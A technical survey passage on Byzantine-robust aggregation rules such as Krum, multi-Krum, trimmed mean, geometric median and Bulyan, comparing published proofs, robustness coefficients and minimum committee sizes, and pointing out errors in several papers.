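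One-pass and iterated multi-Krum can give very different results. Take the five honest values used so far (9.8, 10.0, 10.15, 10.3 and 10.6), let two Byzantine voters both submit 1,000, and set f = 2 and m = 3. The one-pass version averages the three outputs with the lowest published scores, 10.0, 10.15 and 10.3, and returns 10.15. The iterated version first selects 10.0. Six outputs remain, each scored on two neighbours, and 10.3 is selected. Five outputs then remain, each scored on one neighbour. The two copies of 1,000 are each other's nearest neighbour and score zero, so one of them is selected third. The average of the three selected outputs is 340.1.

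Blanchard and colleagues excluded this case by requiring n − m > 2f + 2, which is slightly too strict. The last repetition runs on n − m + 1 outputs, because m − 1 have already been removed, and their theorem for Krum requires at least 2f + 3. It is therefore enough that n − m ≥ 2f + 2, which is one voter fewer than they state. When m = 1, for instance, m-Krum is simply Krum, but their stated condition requires 2f + 4 voters. If bounded error is enough, the minimum drops by one more voter. Published Krum keeps the error bounded with 2f + 2 outputs, and removing outputs cannot increase the largest distance between the honest ones that remain, so n ≥ 2f + m + 1 suffices, one voter more than in the example that fails.

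Their proof for the iterated version is only a sketch that applies the Krum theorem to each repetition, with n − 1 voters, then n − 2, and so on. This requires the noise factor η to grow with n, so that meeting the noise condition for n voters guarantees meeting it for fewer, and they therefore claim the result only "for large enough n". In small committees η often falls as n grows. With two faults it is 6.06 for nine voters but 6.32 for eight, so a committee of nine can meet the condition for nine voters but fail the one for eight, which the second repetition requires.

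The sketch also wrongly assumes that the honest outputs left after a removal are still independent draws with mean g. Krum's choice of which output to remove depends on the values. If Byzantine voters crowd around the high honest values and Krum removes one of those, the remaining honest values tend to be too low. The neighbour-counting argument doesn't need independence, so it still shows that the error is bounded, but the sketch's argument for the noise condition fails.

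For the one-pass version, Blanchard and colleagues had no proof at all in 2017. They listed it as an open problem and recommended it for speed, since repeating Krum m times multiplies the computation by m. (Most of that cost is avoidable, because a program can store the distances and only recompute the scores.)

Later papers sometimes attach the iterated version's condition to the one-pass rule. *ByzSecAgg* (2023), which builds on multi-Krum to aggregate users' model updates, describes averaging the m lowest scores but requires m < n − 2f − 2. This mistake is safe but too restrictive, since with seven voters and two faults it rules out even m = 1. The opposite mistake, using the one-pass range of m in a program that iterates, produces the 340.1 above.

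### The 2019 proof for the one-pass rule

El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2019) addressed the open problem in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, a manuscript they marked as work in progress. Their theorem is that one-pass multi-Krum, with the published count of n − f − 2 neighbours, is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient for n ≥ 2f + 3 and any m up to n − f − 2. A revised version adds Rouault as third author and keeps the same theorem. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020) published the paper under the same title at the International Symposium on Reliable Distributed Systems.

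The idea is to show that the worst of the m selected outputs, the one with the m-th lowest score, satisfies the bound that the 2017 proof gives for the winner. The outputs with lower scores should then satisfy it too. The vectors within a fixed angle of g form a convex cone, so the average of vectors in the cone is also in the cone.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend the largest m that their theorem allows, to speed up training. They estimate that when no voter is Byzantine, multi-Krum with m = n − f − 2 progresses at (n − f − 2)/n of the speed of plain averaging, while Krum may progress at as little as 1/n. For multi-Krum, this is 88% with n = 100 and f = 10, and 43% with n = 7 and f = 2. The estimate optimistically treats the selected outputs as independent, but averaging more of them surely does speed up training in this case.

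The proof copies a step from the 2017 argument, that the Byzantine output's score is at most that of *every* honest output. This is true of Krum's winner but not always of the output ranked m-th, since some honest outputs may have scored lower. Some honest output always scores at least as high as a selected Byzantine one, because at most m − 1 of the m selected outputs can then be honest. But which honest output that is depends on the values, and the proof takes an expectation as if that choice were fixed.

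The noise factor η is also inconsistent. The letter m stands for both the number of outputs averaged and the number of neighbours, and the lemma divides by m where its derivation divides by n − 2f − 2. For seven voters, two faults and m = 3, the lemma gives η = 4.97 and a noise limit of 20% of ‖g‖. The derivation gives 7.35 and 14%, the same as for Krum in 2017. The theorem is true even with the smaller η, but proving it requires a different argument.

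### Error measured against the honest diameter

Farhadkhani and colleagues gave a cleaner proof in a 2022 appendix. It covers one-pass multi-Krum with the modified count of n − f − 1 neighbours, for every n ≥ 2f + 1 and every m up to n − f. They fixed the step that fails in the 2019 proof by comparing a selected Byzantine output with an honest output that the rule did not select. The honest output's score must be at least as high as the Byzantine output's, and they bound the honest score by the honest diameter D without taking an expectation. Their distance limit for the winner of modified Krum therefore applies to the distance between any of the m selected outputs, Byzantine or not, and any honest output.

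Averaging then reduces it. At least m − f of the selected outputs are honest, so for m above f these cancel against the same outputs in the honest mean. Matching up what is left, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that the average lies within

$$\frac{n-m}{n-f}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{n-f}{n-2f}}\right)D$$

of the honest mean. For seven voters and two faults, the error limit falls from 2.29 diameters at m = 1 to 0.92 at m = 5.

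This also gives a bound on the robustness coefficient κ*. The largest distance D between two honest outputs is limited by the honest variance v_S, with D² ≤ 2(n − f)v_S. So if the error is at most λD, then κ* ≤ 2(n − f)λ². For five voters, one fault and m = 4, this gives κ* ≤ 2.32. Farhadkhani and colleagues didn't derive this bound because κ* had not yet been defined.

### The 2026 proof and its claim to be first

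Bareilles and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no theoretical guarantees for multi-Krum were available before their work, which they described as the first proof that the rule is robust.

| Proof | Procedure | What it bounds | Neighbours per score | Largest m | m for n = 5, f = 1 | m for n = 7, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues, 2017 (sketch) | iterated | expected direction | n − f − 2 at first, then fewer | n − 2f − 3 | none | none |
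| El-Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019 | one-pass | expected direction | n − f − 2 | n − f − 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022 | one-pass | error relative to honest diameter | n − f − 1 | n − f | 4 | 5 |
| Bareilles and colleagues, 2026 | one-pass | error relative to honest variance | n − f − 1 | n − f | 4 | 5 |

The claim is wrong as stated. The 2019 theorem is a guarantee, although a weaker kind with a flawed proof. The 2022 result is stronger evidence against the claim, because it covers the same rule, committee sizes and range of m, holds for every possible set of submissions, and implies a finite κ* by the conversion above. El-Mhamdi co-wrote both the 2019 and 2026 papers, and the 2026 paper cites the 2019 one only as an example of work in which Krum appears. Bareilles and colleagues can fairly claim the first explicit bound on multi-Krum's κ* and the first lower bounds specific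 to multi-Krum.

They also wrongly remark that the original Krum used n − f − 1 neighbours and is therefore the same rule as theirs. The original used n − f − 2, so their results are about modified Krum and its averaged form.

### From low scores to a bound on the error

The 2026 argument extends Allouah and colleagues' argument for modified Krum, using the same lists of n − f nearest outputs and the same honest set S. The score s(x) is now the *average* squared distance from x to the outputs in its list.

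With scores defined this way, the earlier limit on the average honest score becomes 2v_S. The average of the m lowest scores is no more than the average score in S, because S has n − f members and m is at most n − f. So the selected outputs have an average score of at most 2v_S, however many of them are Byzantine.

The overlap of at least n − 2f outputs between any list and S then limits how far a low-scoring output can be from x̄_S. For any weight t > 0,

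$$\frac{n-2f}{n-f}\,\|x-\bar x_S\|^2\;\le\;(1+t)\,s(x)+\Big(1+\frac1t\Big)v_S .$$

The fraction becomes the factor (n − f)/(n − 2f) when moved to the right-hand side. The bound includes this factor because we don't know which members of the list are honest, and an average over the n − 2f shared outputs can be up to that many times the average over all n − f.

Averaging this inequality over the selected outputs and putting in 2v_S for their average score makes its right-hand side v_S times 2(1 + t) + 1 + 1/t. Allouah and colleagues in effect took t = 1, which makes this multiplier 6. The best choice is t = 1/√2, which makes it (1 + √2)² ≈ 5.83. Therefore

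$$\kappa^*\;\le\;5.83\cdot\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\qquad\text{for every } m\le n-f .$$

For Krum, this improves the 2023 constant by 3%. For multi-Krum, it shows that averaging does not weaken the guarantee, but it does not show that averaging strengthens it.

To show that it helps, Bareilles and colleagues split the error into the part from selected honest outputs and the part from selected Byzantine ones. The honest outputs' deviations from x̄_S have a total squared length of (n − f)v_S over all of S, so after averaging with weight 1/m each, their contribution to the squared error is at most (n − f)v_S/m. There are at most f Byzantine outputs among the selected, each also has weight 1/m, and the overlap inequality limits how far each can be from x̄_S. Adding the two contributions gives, for m of at least f,

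$$\kappa^*\;\le\;\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{m}}+\frac fm\right)^2 .$$

This bound falls as m grows, but for small m it is worse than the constant bound. With 100 voters and ten faults, it becomes the better of the two at m = 39, so averaging fewer than 39 outputs gives no better guarantee than Krum. With seven voters and two faults, it becomes better at m = 4. When Byzantine voters are a negligible share of a large committee, it becomes better when m is about 17% of the number of voters.

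The constant bound also rescues the 2019 theorem. With the published count, n − 2f − 1 replaces n − 2f in the denominator. Taking expectations as for Krum in the previous section, the expected result of published multi-Krum lies within a noise factor

$$(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{n-f-1}{n-2f-1}}$$

times √d·σ of g. This is 2.96 for five voters and one fault, and 3.41 for seven voters and two faults. It is smaller than the η stated in 2019 for every committee that the theorem covers. It also extends the theorem to n = 2f + 2 and to m = n − f. Neither paper draws this conclusion.

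### Upper and lower bounds on κ*

An upper bound on κ* limits the damage from any attack. A lower bound comes from one particular bad case, and shows that no proof can bring κ* below that value. For Krum, Bareilles and colleagues build the bad case from a nearly even split. Suppose that 49 honest voters submit 1 and 41 submit 0, and that ten Byzantine voters also submit 0. Zero now has 51 supporters and the lower score, so Krum returns 0 although most honest voters submitted 1. The general result is

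$$\kappa^*_{\text{Krum}}\;\ge\;\frac{n-2}{n-2f+2}\ \text{ for even } n,\qquad \frac{n-1}{n-2f+1}\ \text{ for odd } n .$$

Multi-Krum copes well with this case. With m = 90 it averages all 51 zeros and 39 of the ones and returns 0.43, against an honest mean of 0.54. Its weakness is an honest outlier. Let four honest voters submit −1, 0, 0 and 0, and let one Byzantine voter submit 0.99. The Byzantine value is slightly nearer to the zeros than −1 is, so it scores slightly lower. With m = 4 the rule drops the honest −1, keeps the Byzantine 0.99, and returns about 0.25 when the honest mean is −0.25. Krum returns 0 here, which halves the error. This construction gives, for n > 3f,

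$$\kappa^*_{m=n-f}\;\ge\;\frac{4f}{n-2f},$$

four times the lower bound that holds for every rule.

| Voters (n) | Fault bound (f) | κ* of Krum | κ* of multi-Krum, m = n − f | Upper bound converted from 2022, m = n − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 to 7.77 | 1.33 to 4.43 | 2.32 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.50 to 9.71 | 2.67 to 7.13 | 8.40 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.20 to 6.56 | 0.50 to 2.62 | 9.44 |

The square root of κ* is the worst-case error, measured in standard deviations of the honest outputs. With 100 voters and ten faults, this error is therefore between 1.1 and 2.6 standard deviations for Krum and between 0.7 and 1.6 for multi-Krum.

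These ranges overlap in every row. Multi-Krum's upper bound is never worse than Krum's, but its lower bound is higher than Krum's at five and seven voters, so Bareilles and colleagues are only partly right to say that multi-Krum's bounds are never worse. Their bounds also cannot prove that multi-Krum has a smaller κ* than Krum, because their upper bound for m = n − f is always at least n/(n − 2f) and their lower bound for Krum is always less than that.

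The 2022 bound is the tighter of the two when f is small compared with √n, and for 100 voters it is tighter up to four faults. With 11 voters and one fault, it gives multi-Krum a κ* of at most 0.84 at m = 10, while Krum's is at least 1.00, so averaging provably improves the worst case. The same comparison proves an improvement for every larger committee with one fault, and for 100 voters with up to three faults. For committees of five or seven, these bounds don't settle whether averaging improves the worst case, and an exact calculation of κ* would be needed.

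### How many outputs to average

Bareilles and colleagues call m = n − f the strongest candidate for the best robustness, because it has the smallest upper bound. I think this is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the lower bound moves the other way. For m up to n − 2f, the honest-outlier case gives only f/(n − 2f). As m rises from n − 2f to n − f, the rule has to admit more and more of the Byzantine values, and the lower bound quadruples. (The formula for general m in their appendix has a slip that makes it too low in this range. At n = 100, f = 10 and m = 90 it gives 0.45, where their theorem gives 0.50.)

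With 100 voters and ten faults, κ* lies between 0.125 and 2.97 for m = 80 and between 0.50 and 2.62 for m = 90, so either could be the better choice. The case for a large m is clearer when Byzantine voters are rare and noise among honest voters is the main problem, because the 1/m reduction in variance applies in every round, while the worst case occurs in few rounds.

As with Krum, the 2022 and 2026 bounds apply to a program that implements the published rule if the user enters one fault fewer than the true number, but still sets m from the true number. With seven voters and two faults, the user would enter f = 1 for the scores and average at most five outputs. A program that automatically sets m to n − f from the entered value would average six outputs, including at least one Byzantine output.

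### When the result must be a single text

A committee that must return one of its texts does not benefit directly from averaging. The collector has to set m = 1 or find a way to use the average to pick a submission.

The obvious way back is to return the submission nearest to the multi-Krum average. Its error is still bounded. Some honest output lies within √((κ + 1)v_S) of the average, where κ is any upper bound for multi-Krum, and the nearest submission is at least as close. The coefficient for the whole procedure is then at most

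$$\left(\sqrt{\kappa}+\sqrt{\kappa+1}\right)^2 .$$

The coefficient is 11.2 for five voters and one fault, and 12.4 for 100 voters and ten faults, compared with 7.77 and 6.56 for Krum. These are upper bounds, so the indirect method may do better than Krum in practice, but its guarantee is worse in these cases. It has the better guarantee when faults are very rare. With 100 voters and one fault, its coefficient is at most 1.8, while Krum's upper bound is 5.9.

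Some of the loss from returning a real submission is unavoidable. When the honest voters can split evenly between two answers, every selection rule has κ* of at least 1, whereas multi-Krum with 11 voters and one fault has κ* below 0.84, so the loss in that case is at least 0.16.

A collector of texts can instead shortlist the m outputs with the lowest scores. By the 2022 lemma, the distance from each shortlisted output to every honest output is at most a fixed multiple of the honest diameter. By the 2026 argument, picking one at random keeps the *average* squared error within Krum's bound of 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f) times v_S. With m = n − f, five voters and one fault give a shortlist of four, and seven voters and two faults give a shortlist of five. At least three outputs are honest in each case. The collector can then apply a check that doesn't depend on distance, such as running each shortlisted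 program against a set of tests.

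## Proofs for medians, trimmed means, smallest-diameter subsets and Bulyan

Krum and multi-Krum score each output vector by its distances to other outputs. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean instead treat each component of the vectors as a separate vote on a number. The geometric median and the smallest-diameter subset use whole vectors, but not Krum's scores. These last four rules need only 2f + 1 voters. Bulyan, which combines Krum with a coordinate-wise step, needs 4f + 3.

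### Coordinate-wise median

For each component, the collector sorts the n submitted values and takes the middle one. If n is even, it usually takes the mean of the two middle values.

With n ≥ 2f + 1, each component of the coordinate-wise median has at least one honest value at or below it and at least one at or above it. Byzantine voters can therefore move each component within the range of the honest values, but not outside it. With n = 2f, they can supply one of the two middle values and make it as large as they like.

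Allouah and colleagues prove a bound on the robustness coefficient κ* of

$$4\left(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\right)^2 .$$

The proof starts with single numbers. It extends to vectors of any length because both the squared error and the honest variance are sums over the components. The result improved on the 2022 analysis by Farhadkhani and colleagues, whose bound contains a factor that grows with the number of components or voters.

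For seven voters and two faults, the 2023 bound is 11.1. The true coefficient is much smaller, as a short derivation that is not in either paper shows. Take an odd n. The middle value has (n + 1)/2 values at or above it, counting itself, and at most f of these are Byzantine. So at least k = (n + 1)/2 − f honest values are at or above the result. If the result exceeds the honest mean by e, these k values are at least e above the mean, and the other (n − 1)/2 honest values must balance them from below. The honest variance is then at least 2ke²/(n − 1), which gives

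$$\kappa^*_{\text{median}}=\frac{n-1}{n-2f+1}\qquad\text{for odd } n .$$

This is an equality because the nearly even split that Bareilles and colleagues used against Krum is just as bad for the median. For even n, the same counting argument gives an upper bound of n/(n − 2f).

The median's coefficient is 1.00 for five voters and one fault, and 1.50 for seven voters and two faults. These are also the lower bounds for modified Krum, so in a committee of odd size the median's worst case is never worse than modified Krum's. Multi-Krum with m = n − f has lower bounds of 1.33 and 2.67 at these sizes, so its worst case is worse than the median's.

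### Trimmed mean

The trimmed mean discards the f largest and the f smallest values of each component and averages the n − 2f that remain. It needs n ≥ 2f + 1 because otherwise no values would remain. With n = 2f + 1, one value remains and the rule is the coordinate-wise median.

Allouah and colleagues prove that κ* ≤ 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² for the trimmed mean. In their proof, if a Byzantine value survives the trimming, at least one of the f largest values and one of the f smallest must be honest. One of these honest values is at least as far from the honest mean as the Byzantine value is, so the honest variance limits the error the Byzantine value can cause. They also prove that no rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), and they describe the trimmed mean as optimal up to a constant factor.

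In fact the constant is 1. The j-th largest value that survives the trimming has at least f + j values at or above it, counting itself, and at least j of these are honest. It therefore cannot exceed the j-th largest honest value. It follows that the trimmed mean is at most the average of the n − 2f largest honest values. If that average exceeds the honest mean by e, the other f honest values must balance it, and the honest variance is at least e²(n − 2f)/f. The same argument applies from below, so

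$$\kappa^*_{\text{trimmed mean}}=\frac{f}{n-2f} .$$

So no rule has a lower κ* than the trimmed mean at any committee size. For five voters and one fault, the trimmed mean's coefficient is 0.33 and Krum's is at least 1.00. For seven voters and two faults, the trimmed mean's is 0.67 and Krum's is at least 1.50. For 100 voters and ten faults, the trimmed mean's is 0.125 and Krum's is at least 1.20.

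On the seven values used so far (9.8, 10.0, 10.15, 10.3, 10.6, 18.475 and 60), with f = 2, the rule discards two values at each end and returns 10.35. The error is 0.18, below the guaranteed bound of 0.22.

This result also helps a committee that must return one of its texts. The collector can compute the trimmed mean of the embeddings and return the submission nearest to it. By the argument given earlier for multi-Krum, the coefficient of the whole procedure is at most

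$$\frac{\left(\sqrt f+\sqrt{n-f}\right)^2}{n-2f} .$$

This is 3.0 for five voters with one fault and 4.4 for seven voters with two faults. The corresponding upper bounds for Krum are 7.77 and 9.71. The procedure has a smaller upper bound than Krum at every committee size. Krum may still do as well in practice, since its exact coefficient could be far below its upper bound.

### Geometric median

Coordinate-wise rules can return a vector that resembles none of the submissions. If three voters submit (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), although every submission has length one. The result also depends on the choice of axes, and the axes of an embedding space usually have no particular meaning.

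The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the submissions, avoids both problems. In this example, it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). For single numbers, it is the ordinary median.

Allouah and colleagues prove the same bound for it, 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))², with the triangle inequality. Let e be the distance from the geometric median to the honest mean. If an honest output is at distance r from the honest mean, it is at least e − r from the geometric median. If a Byzantine output is at distance R from the honest mean, it is at least R − e from the geometric median. Adding these limits over all n outputs gives a total of at least (n − 2f)e, plus every R, minus every r. But the geometric median minimizes the total distance, so this total is at most what the honest mean would give, which is every R plus every r. The Byzantine distances cancel, leaving

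$$(n-2f)\,e\;\le\;2\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\| .$$

The minimum of 2f + 1 voters comes from the factor n − 2f, which is the number of honest voters left after each Byzantine voter offsets one of them.

The geometric median coincides with the ordinary median on the number line, so its coefficient is at least 1.00 for five voters with one fault and at least 1.50 for seven voters with two. The upper bounds for these two cases are 7.11 and 11.1. The geometric median has no general formula, so programs approximate it step by step. Allouah and colleagues give the running time of one such method as O(dn + d/ε²) for precision ε.

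### Smallest-diameter subset

Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) examines every subset of n − f outputs and returns the average of the one with the smallest diameter, which is the largest distance between any two members. Allouah and colleagues trace the rule to a 1985 paper by Rousseeuw.

Blanchard and colleagues rejected such a search because of the computation it requires, which depends on the number of ways to leave out f of n outputs. There are about 17 trillion ways for 100 voters and ten faults, but only 10 for five voters and two faults and 35 for seven voters and three faults. For a small committee, the collector computes the distances once and then compares at most a few dozen subsets, so the amount of computation doesn't matter.

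The minimum committee size is again 2f + 1, because any two subsets of n − f outputs then share at least n − 2f ≥ 1 member. With 2f voters, f identical Byzantine outputs form a subset of diameter zero that contains no honest output.

The shared member also limits the error. The chosen subset has a diameter of at most D, the diameter of the honest outputs, because the honest outputs were themselves a candidate. Each Byzantine member is therefore within D of the shared member, which is within D of every honest output. The two subsets differ in at most f members, each with weight 1/(n − f), so the error is at most

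$$\frac{2f}{n-f}\,D .$$

Farhadkhani and colleagues give this bound and prove that no rule can have a factor below f/(n − f). The smallest-diameter subset's factor is therefore at most twice the lowest possible.

The smallest-diameter rule does less well when measured against the honest variance. The conversion used earlier for multi-Krum gives κ* ≤ 8f²/(n − f), which is 2.0 for five voters and one fault and 6.4 for seven voters and two faults. In one bad case, five honest voters submit −1, −0.01, 0, 0 and 0, and two Byzantine voters both submit 0.98. The honest subset has diameter 1, but the three zeros and the two Byzantine values have diameter 0.98. The rule therefore averages those five and returns 0.39, although the honest mean is −0.20. The trimmed mean returns 0 on the same inputs.

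Extending this example to other committee sizes shows that

$$\kappa^*_{\text{subset}}\;\ge\;\frac{(f+1)^2}{n-f-1} .$$

When f is a fixed share of n, this lower bound grows linearly with n. A single honest outlier barely changes the variance of a large committee but determines its diameter, and the Byzantine voters can then exploit the full diameter. The rule therefore suits small committees, where it needs less computation and its guarantee is stronger.

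### Outputs that are far off in one component

Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee and κ* both concern the whole vector. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) identified a weakness in such guarantees when the vectors have many components. An output can be close to the others in total distance and still be far off in one component.

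Suppose seven voters, one of them Byzantine, submit vectors of 10,000 components. The honest outputs have independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each component, so two of them are typically about 141 apart, a squared distance of about 20,000. The Byzantine voter submits the mean of the six honest outputs with 100 added to one component. This vector is only about 135 from each honest output, because averaging has removed most of the noise from the other 9,999 components. Under published Krum with f = 1, it scores about 73,300, lower than the honest outputs' 78,300 or so, and Krum therefore selects a vector that is wrong by 100 standard deviations in the component the attacker chose.

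This does not violate Krum's guarantee, because the squared error of about 10,000 is only 1.2 times the honest variance of about 8,300. In general, an attacker can hide an error of about √d times the noise per component.

Such an error matters in training because a neural network's loss has many flat regions, some much worse than others. An attacker that controls even one component may steer the model towards a poor region, even if training provably converges. *Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2019), an early version of the multi-Krum paper, therefore distinguishes weak from strong resilience. Weak resilience means that training reaches a point where the gradient is zero. Strong resilience also requires each component of the result to be within order 1/√d of the same component of some honest output, which is the natural scale if the total noise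 stays fixed as d grows.

They argue that weak resilience may be enough in practice, because a good attack takes a lot of computation. By their estimate, an attacker facing 100 voters and a billion parameters would need about 10²⁰ operations per step to find the most harmful vector that the rule still accepts. But an attacker who only wants to distort one component can average the honest outputs and change one number, which takes about 10¹¹ operations.

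The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean aren't vulnerable to this attack. Their inputs in the attacked component are six honest values and one that is 100 too high, and both rules return a value within the honest range. For a fixed committee size, they therefore meet the componentwise condition for strong resilience with only 2f + 1 voters.

### Bulyan and its minimum of 4f + 3 voters

The 2018 paper proposed Bulyan, which selects outputs by total distance, then combines them component by component. With Krum as the selection rule, it works as follows.

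1. Select θ outputs by running Krum repeatedly, as in iterated multi-Krum.
2. For each component, find the median of the θ selected values.
3. Average the θ − 2f values nearest to that median.

The minimum committee size follows from applying Krum's theorem to every call. The last call has n − θ + 1 outputs to choose from and needs at least 2f + 3, so

$$\theta\;\le\;n-2f-2 .$$

All f Byzantine outputs may be in the selected set, so the median stage needs θ ≥ 2f + 1 to have an honest majority. Since θ can be at most n − 2f − 2, this requires n − 2f − 2 ≥ 2f + 1, which means n ≥ 4f + 3.

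With seven voters and one fault, Bulyan keeps 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 outputs. For each component, it then averages 3 − 2 = 1 value, the middle of the three. In the example with 10,000 components, Krum's first selection may well be the Byzantine output. But the other two selected outputs are honest, so the value that is 100 too high is never in the middle. At the minimum committee size for any f, Bulyan likewise keeps 2f + 1 outputs and returns their coordinate-wise median.

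Papers give different values for θ. Guerraoui and colleagues use n − 2f − 2 in their appendix, as derived above. The 2018 paper uses n − 2f, as do *A Little Is Enough* (2019), by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, and *FedGraM* (2025), which proposes a different defence. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui use n − 2f − 2 in their definition but n − 2f in their proof. With n − 2f selections, the last Krum call has only 2f + 1 outputs to choose from, which is too few for published Krum.

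Bulyan's own error is still bounded with the larger count, because the selected set contains at most f Byzantine outputs whatever the last calls select, and the median stage tolerates that many. But the proof that each selected output satisfies Krum's guarantee fails. *A Little Is Enough* justifies the count by noting that each call has more than 2f inputs, which is enough for modified Krum but not for the published rule. Bulyan over modified Krum could keep n − 2f outputs and would need only 4f + 1 voters, which is five, nine and thirteen for one, two and three faults.

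It is doubtful that the extra voters Bulyan needs are worth having. Guerraoui and colleagues give Bulyan the same noise condition as Krum. With seven voters, one of them faulty, the honest voters' noise must be below 24% of the gradient's length, whereas their condition for the coordinate-wise median allows 41%.

Bulyan also compares poorly by κ*. At its minimum committee size, every component of its output lies within the honest range, so κ* is at most n − f − 1, or 5 for seven voters. Suppose three honest voters submit 0, three submit 1, and the Byzantine voter submits 0. Bulyan keeps two zeros and a one and returns 0, so κ* is at least 1. The trimmed mean has a κ* of 0.2 for the same n and f and also protects each component, so these guarantees give no reason to prefer Bulyan.

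El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui also propose Multi-Bulyan, which uses multi-Krum for the selection. They estimate its speed without Byzantine voters at (n − 2f − 2)/n of plain averaging, or 43% for seven voters and one fault. This estimate is optimistic, because the median stage averages only n − 4f − 2 values per component. With seven voters and one fault, that leaves only the middle of three values. If the values are normally distributed, the middle one has about 45% of the variance of a single value, compared with 33% for the mean of all three.

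### Nearest-neighbour mixing

In nearest-neighbour mixing, the collector replaces each output with the average of the n − f outputs nearest to it, including itself, and then applies Krum, a median or any other rule to the n averages. Allouah and colleagues introduced it for honest voters who disagree because they work from different data.

On the seven values with f = 2, the five values nearest to any honest value are the five honest ones, so all five become 10.17. The value 18.475 becomes 11.905, because its five nearest values include four honest ones, and 60 becomes 21.905. Krum and the median now both return 10.17, the exact honest mean.

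Mixing works less perfectly when Byzantine outputs are close enough to enter the honest lists. But each list has n − f members and so does the honest set S, so the two differ in at most f outputs. Allouah and colleagues use this to show that the average squared distance from the mixed honest outputs to x̄_S is at most 8f/(n − f) times v_S. If the rule that follows has coefficient κ, the combination then has a coefficient of at most

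$$\kappa'\;=\;\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1) .$$

This bound is very useful when faults are rare. With 100 voters and one fault, it reduces Krum's upper bound from 5.9 to 0.56. With ten faults it gives 6.7, slightly worse than the 6.6 for Krum alone. The factor 8f/(n − f) is below 1 only when n exceeds 9f, so the bound gives no improvement for committees of three to seven voters. With one fault, it first improves on Krum's upper bound at 11 voters. These are only upper bounds, though, and the example shows that mixing can help a small committee considerably on particular outputs.

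For the trimmed mean, the bound after mixing is 8f/(n − 2f), eight times the exact coefficient without mixing. Mixing cannot improve the worst case of a rule that is already optimal, but Allouah and colleagues still recommend it before the trimmed mean because it raised accuracy in their training experiments. They suggest that an average-case analysis might explain the gain.

An older preliminary step, bucketing, puts the outputs into random groups of s and averages each group. This reduces the variance of the honest outputs only on average over the random groupings. One Byzantine output can corrupt a whole group's average, so the corrupt share can grow by a factor of s. Keeping an honest majority in the worst case requires s to be at most n/(2f). For seven voters and two faults, that limit is 1.75, so every group has one member and bucketing leaves the outputs unchanged.

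Both steps turn Krum into a blending rule, because it now chooses among averages. A committee that needs one of the submitted texts must again find the submission nearest to the result.

### Minimum committee sizes

The table lists the smallest committee for which each rule has the stated guarantee. All entries assume a trusted collector, and committees without one generally need more voters.

| Rule | Minimum n | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 | Guarantee | Result |
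|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published Krum | 2f + 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | (α, f)-Byzantine resilience | selection |
| Published multi-Krum, one-pass | 2f + 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | (α, f)-Byzantine resilience | blending |
| Published multi-Krum, iterated, m = 2 | 2f + m + 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | bounded error | blending |
| Modified Krum | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | finite κ* | selection |
| Modified multi-Krum, one-pass | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | finite κ* | blending |
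| Medoid with plain distances | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | bounded error | selection |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | finite κ* | blending |
| Trimmed mean | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | finite κ* | blending |
| Submission nearest to the trimmed mean | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | finite κ* | selection |
| Geometric median | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | finite κ* | blending |
| Smallest-diameter subset | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | finite κ* | blending |
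| Bulyan over published Krum | 4f + 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, and bounded error in each component | blending |

The entries for one-pass published rules and for Bulyan are the committee sizes in the original theorems, although 2f + 2 voters are enough for published Krum.

A committee of the minimum size has a weak guarantee even under the best rule. At 2f + 1 voters the trimmed mean has κ* = f, so with three faults among seven voters it can miss the honest mean by √3 ≈ 1.7 honest standard deviations. Adding two voters lowers κ* substantially, from 1 to 0.33 with one fault (three voters to five) and from 2 to 0.67 with two faults (five voters to seven).

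## Impossibility results that bind every rule

Most of the rules above work with 2f + 1 voters. No rule works with fewer if it relies only on the submitted outputs, and some error is unavoidable even with more voters. These limits hold even with a trusted collector. Without one, the committee usually has to be larger.

### Why no rule tolerates half the committee

Suppose half the voters submit 0 and the other half submit a large number M. The voters at 0 may be honest and those at M Byzantine, or the reverse. The submissions are the same in both situations, so the rule returns the same result. The distances from that result to 0 and to M add up to at least M, so in one of the two situations the rule misses the honest value by at least M/2, even though the honest voters agree exactly. Since M can be any number, κ* is infinite. Choosing the result at random doesn't help, because the average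 distances also add up to at least M.

If Byzantine voters are in the majority, let n − f voters submit 0 and the other f submit M. The honest voters may be the n − f who submitted 0 or any n − f of those who submitted M, so the same contradiction follows.

(α, f)-Byzantine resilience fails for a similar reason. If half the committee submits noisy vectors with mean g and the other half submits equally noisy vectors with mean −g, either half could be the honest one. The rule's expected output would then need a positive scalar product with both g and −g, which is impossible however small the noise is.

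Bounded error alone is an exception, since even a rule that always returns zero has it. But the two-group argument shows that bounded error is impossible for any rule that shifts with its inputs, meaning that adding 5 to every submission adds 5 to the result.

The argument also assumes that the collector has no other information. If it knows that a particular voter is honest, or can run the submitted programs against reliable tests, it may be able to tell the two situations apart.

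### The smallest possible error

Allouah and colleagues prove that every rule has

$$\kappa^*\;\ge\;\frac{f}{n-2f} .$$

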